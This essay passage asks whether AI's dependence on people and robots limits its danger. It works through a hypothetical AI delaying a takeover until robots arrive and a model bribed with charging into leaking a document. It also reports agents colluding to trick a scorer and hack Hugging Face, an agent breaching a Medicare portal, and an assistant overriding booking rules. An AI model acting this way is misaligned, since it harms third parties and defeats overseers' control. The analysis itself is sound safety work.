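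The argument also assumes an AI that understands its own position. Richards and colleagues mention that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, probably helped to cause a mass extinction, to show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win. But the plants changed the atmosphere without any plan, and most other species died. A system with great power over industry and poor judgement could likewise destroy people it needed.

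### What a dependent machine has reason to protect

An AI that needs people has a reason to keep enough of them to maintain a machine economy, which may take far fewer than eight billion. Similarly, people can't live without the oxygen that plants produce, but they still clear forests, mow lawns and grow the crops they want where they want them.

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories able to make 10 million humanoid robots a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 operating staff. The upper total of 160,000 is roughly one person in 50,000 worldwide. The estimate leaves out miners, parts makers and the farmers who feed everybody, so the full number would be far higher, but there is no reason to think it would include everyone.

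Still, dependence has protected people in the past. Binder observes that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has supported political accountability. Rulers funded by oil can ignore their people, and often do. An AI that needed millions of skilled workers would probably have to treat them tolerably, because they could strike. That protection would end once machines could do their work, much as engines replaced horses on farms and in cavalries.

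An AI that expects its dependence to end also has a reason to wait. Suppose it would have a 5 per cent chance of taking control today, and a 60 per cent chance once robots can maintain its hardware. Each year, people have a 20 per cent chance of noticing its aim and training it away. If the robots are five years off, waiting gives it a 0.8⁵ × 0.6, or about 20 per cent, chance of success. On these invented numbers, waiting is better than acting now as long as the robots arrive within 11 years. The AI's good behaviour in the meantime would be weak evidence about its aims. But each extra year of dependence gives people another chance to discover those aims, so the dependence that the objection relies on is still valuable.

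An AI might also get people to do its physical work. Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons, but they say society should fight such manipulation as it now fights phishing, with education and software. That is sensible, though an AI that can pay people doesn't have to deceive them. In an earlier project by Anthropic, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office while people did the physical work. Binder compares watching it to watching a child run a lemonade stand, so the project is evidence that this arrangement is possible, but not that Claude was good at business.

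### Beach balls and butter

How long an AI without hands will need people depends largely on robots. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. They were randomly split into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors.

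Neither team got a dog to retrieve a ball by itself. The team with Claude set its dog walking at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser had to grab the dog and switch it off. The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't measure precisely how much Claude helped.

Less than a year later, in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without.

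The AI still couldn't get the robot dog to fetch the ball. Its program could move the dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards home, but it controlled the pushes poorly. People who steer the dog by hand see where the last push sent the ball and adjust the next one. Researchers who study embodiment have always emphasised this loop between movement and sensing, and they can fairly claim to have expected the difficulty. However, a researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could write one too, given more time and better tools.

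*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a robot with wheels but no arms, so the models had no hands to control. The study comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings. The models chose simple actions, such as driving to a point on a map, to deliver butter to somebody in an office. Each model attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people controlled the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

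| Controller | Average over six tasks | Finding the packages | Noticing that the user had moved | Waiting until the user took the butter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

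In one run, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and headed for its charger six seconds later. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further to reason about the physical world, did worse than the general Gemini 2.5 Pro, though a gap of four successes in 30 attempts could be chance. In 2025, these models were therefore held back by misjudging people and places as well as by their lack of hands. All of them are now well behind the best models, so the scores are a better guide to which abilities are hard than to what AI can do at the end of 2026.

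Sharrock and colleagues also tried to exploit a model's dependence on its power supply. They let the robot's battery run low, led the model to believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. If a model can be bribed with electricity, whoever controls the charger has influence over it, and that person may want something harmful.

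### Hands, drones and towels

Controlling a body directly is harder still. When Berman and colleagues had models move a simulated robot arm step by step, the best model completed 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models managed less than one, so the researchers paused the simulation between commands. The models did much better when they supervised a separate controller that could already move the joints.

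Richards and colleagues wrote that AI "cannot physically hunt us". Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports a 2026 test of something close to this, in which Andon Labs had models program a drone to find and follow a particular person in an office. On four of the five subtasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, did at least as well as software that people had written with AI help. With a real drone, it followed the person more closely than that software did. But it misjudged the layout of the office and flew the drone into a wall that it had taken for a doorway.

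Rodney Brooks expects hands to remain a problem for much longer. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous, even though investors are spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training them. He also thinks two-legged robots aren't yet safe to stand near when they walk. He expects plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, but he thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people.

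Cloth shows why dexterity is hard. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a test in which a robot must separate two pieces of fabric. Too much force distorts the fabric, and too little lets it slip away. Yet robots are improving at household work with soft materials. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that robots from Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

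That improvement counts somewhat against Brooks, because more training data made a large difference. But the robot fails to finish 44 per cent of its household tasks, so it is far from being able to repair a power station.

Binder instead suggests that machines may not need dexterous hands. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with two-fingered hooks. Factories require dexterity because engineers designed them around workers with hands, but engineers could design new ones around simple grippers. This is a strong reply in the long run, but existing power grids and chip factories are full of equipment that only a person can reach and repair. Cost is another obstacle. According to an Anthropic index, robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings,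 but are cost-competitive for just 0.3 per cent.

### How soon robots could build robots

Denain and Rivière put production in 2025 at about 16,000 humanoids. The industry tracker HumanoidMegaHub cites a Counterpoint Research count of more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth, so many of these robots aren't doing industrial work. Companies that want humanoids for industry are still cautious. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year plan for warehouses that depends on successful trials.

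Demand for robots would surge if they could do most manual work. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could grow if such a surge began at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

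These figures assume that people run the factories. Binder calculates what would happen if people didn't have to, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In today's economy, extra factories soon run short of workers. If factories could also make the workers, nearly all output could go into expansion, and Binder finds that production would double about once a year. If half the output went to people instead, production would double every 20 months.

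The calculation assumes that AI can do any human job at a competitive cost, which Binder says current systems are not close to doing, and that the economy already has its robots. Reaching that point from today's factories would take longer, and electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. After that, growth would be fast. A stock of 3 million robots that doubled every year would reach about 3 billion in ten years, not far short of the number of people who now work.

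An AI economy could become enormous while still depending on people. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. An economist would therefore see the remaining human work as a minor obstacle, but to people worried about losing control it might be the most valuable work in the world, because everything else would stop if those workers did. The dependence would end only when machines could do the last essential tasks, which Binder expects to happen before the 20-fold growth is complete.

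### Break-ins that needed no body

An AI can harm people even if it can't survive without them. In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved. The three investigators, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI.

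OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal store of software packages. Within a week they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many aimed to trick the automatic scorer into passing tasks they couldn't solve. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent found working credentials exposed on the internet, and later discovered that a specially made dataset could make the company's server reveal unrelated data. Another then ran its own commands on the servers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway.

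A month earlier, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

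Smaller systems can cause similar problems on a smaller scale. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change.

These incidents show that AI can do damage without robots. In each case the system went beyond what anyone had approved in order to complete a task, which is roughly what Russell's argument about omitted values predicts. The incidents are consistent with the claim that AI still needs people, because none of these systems could have run a power station.

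The Medicare breach also shows that people can't use their control of the electricity to stop something they haven't noticed. The agent broke in on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for about a day and a half.

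### The network as a situation

The agents at OpenAI were situated in an environment, the network. They discovered one another by noticing traces of other agents' requests in the package store. They left messages there and changed their plans when replies came. Some set up tripwires to send the others information after their own runs had finished. Others tried to crash the programs they were supposed to attack, to see whether the store would load an easier version instead.

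Like Brooks's airline reservation system, these agents were situated but not embodied, though they also explored their surroundings and altered them for later use. This weakens the objection that worries about AI depend on an intelligence that isn't situated anywhere. If surroundings limit what a mind can achieve, as Chollet argued, the internet still leaves room to achieve a lot, because it reaches most of the world's institutions and an intruder learns within seconds whether an attack has worked.

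An enactivist would reply that nothing was at stake for these agents. Some of them volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. A creature whose goals came from staying alive would usually be more careful with itself. But the agents' willingness to sacrifice their own chances made them harder for the people defending Hugging Face to deal with, since the group could learn things that no agent protecting its own score would have risked finding out.

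The agents still depended on computers that people controlled. By the morning of 12 July many of their runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little in the attack that would help them fool the scorer, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Ending a run is a good way to stop an agent, as long as it hasn't copied itself elsewhere.
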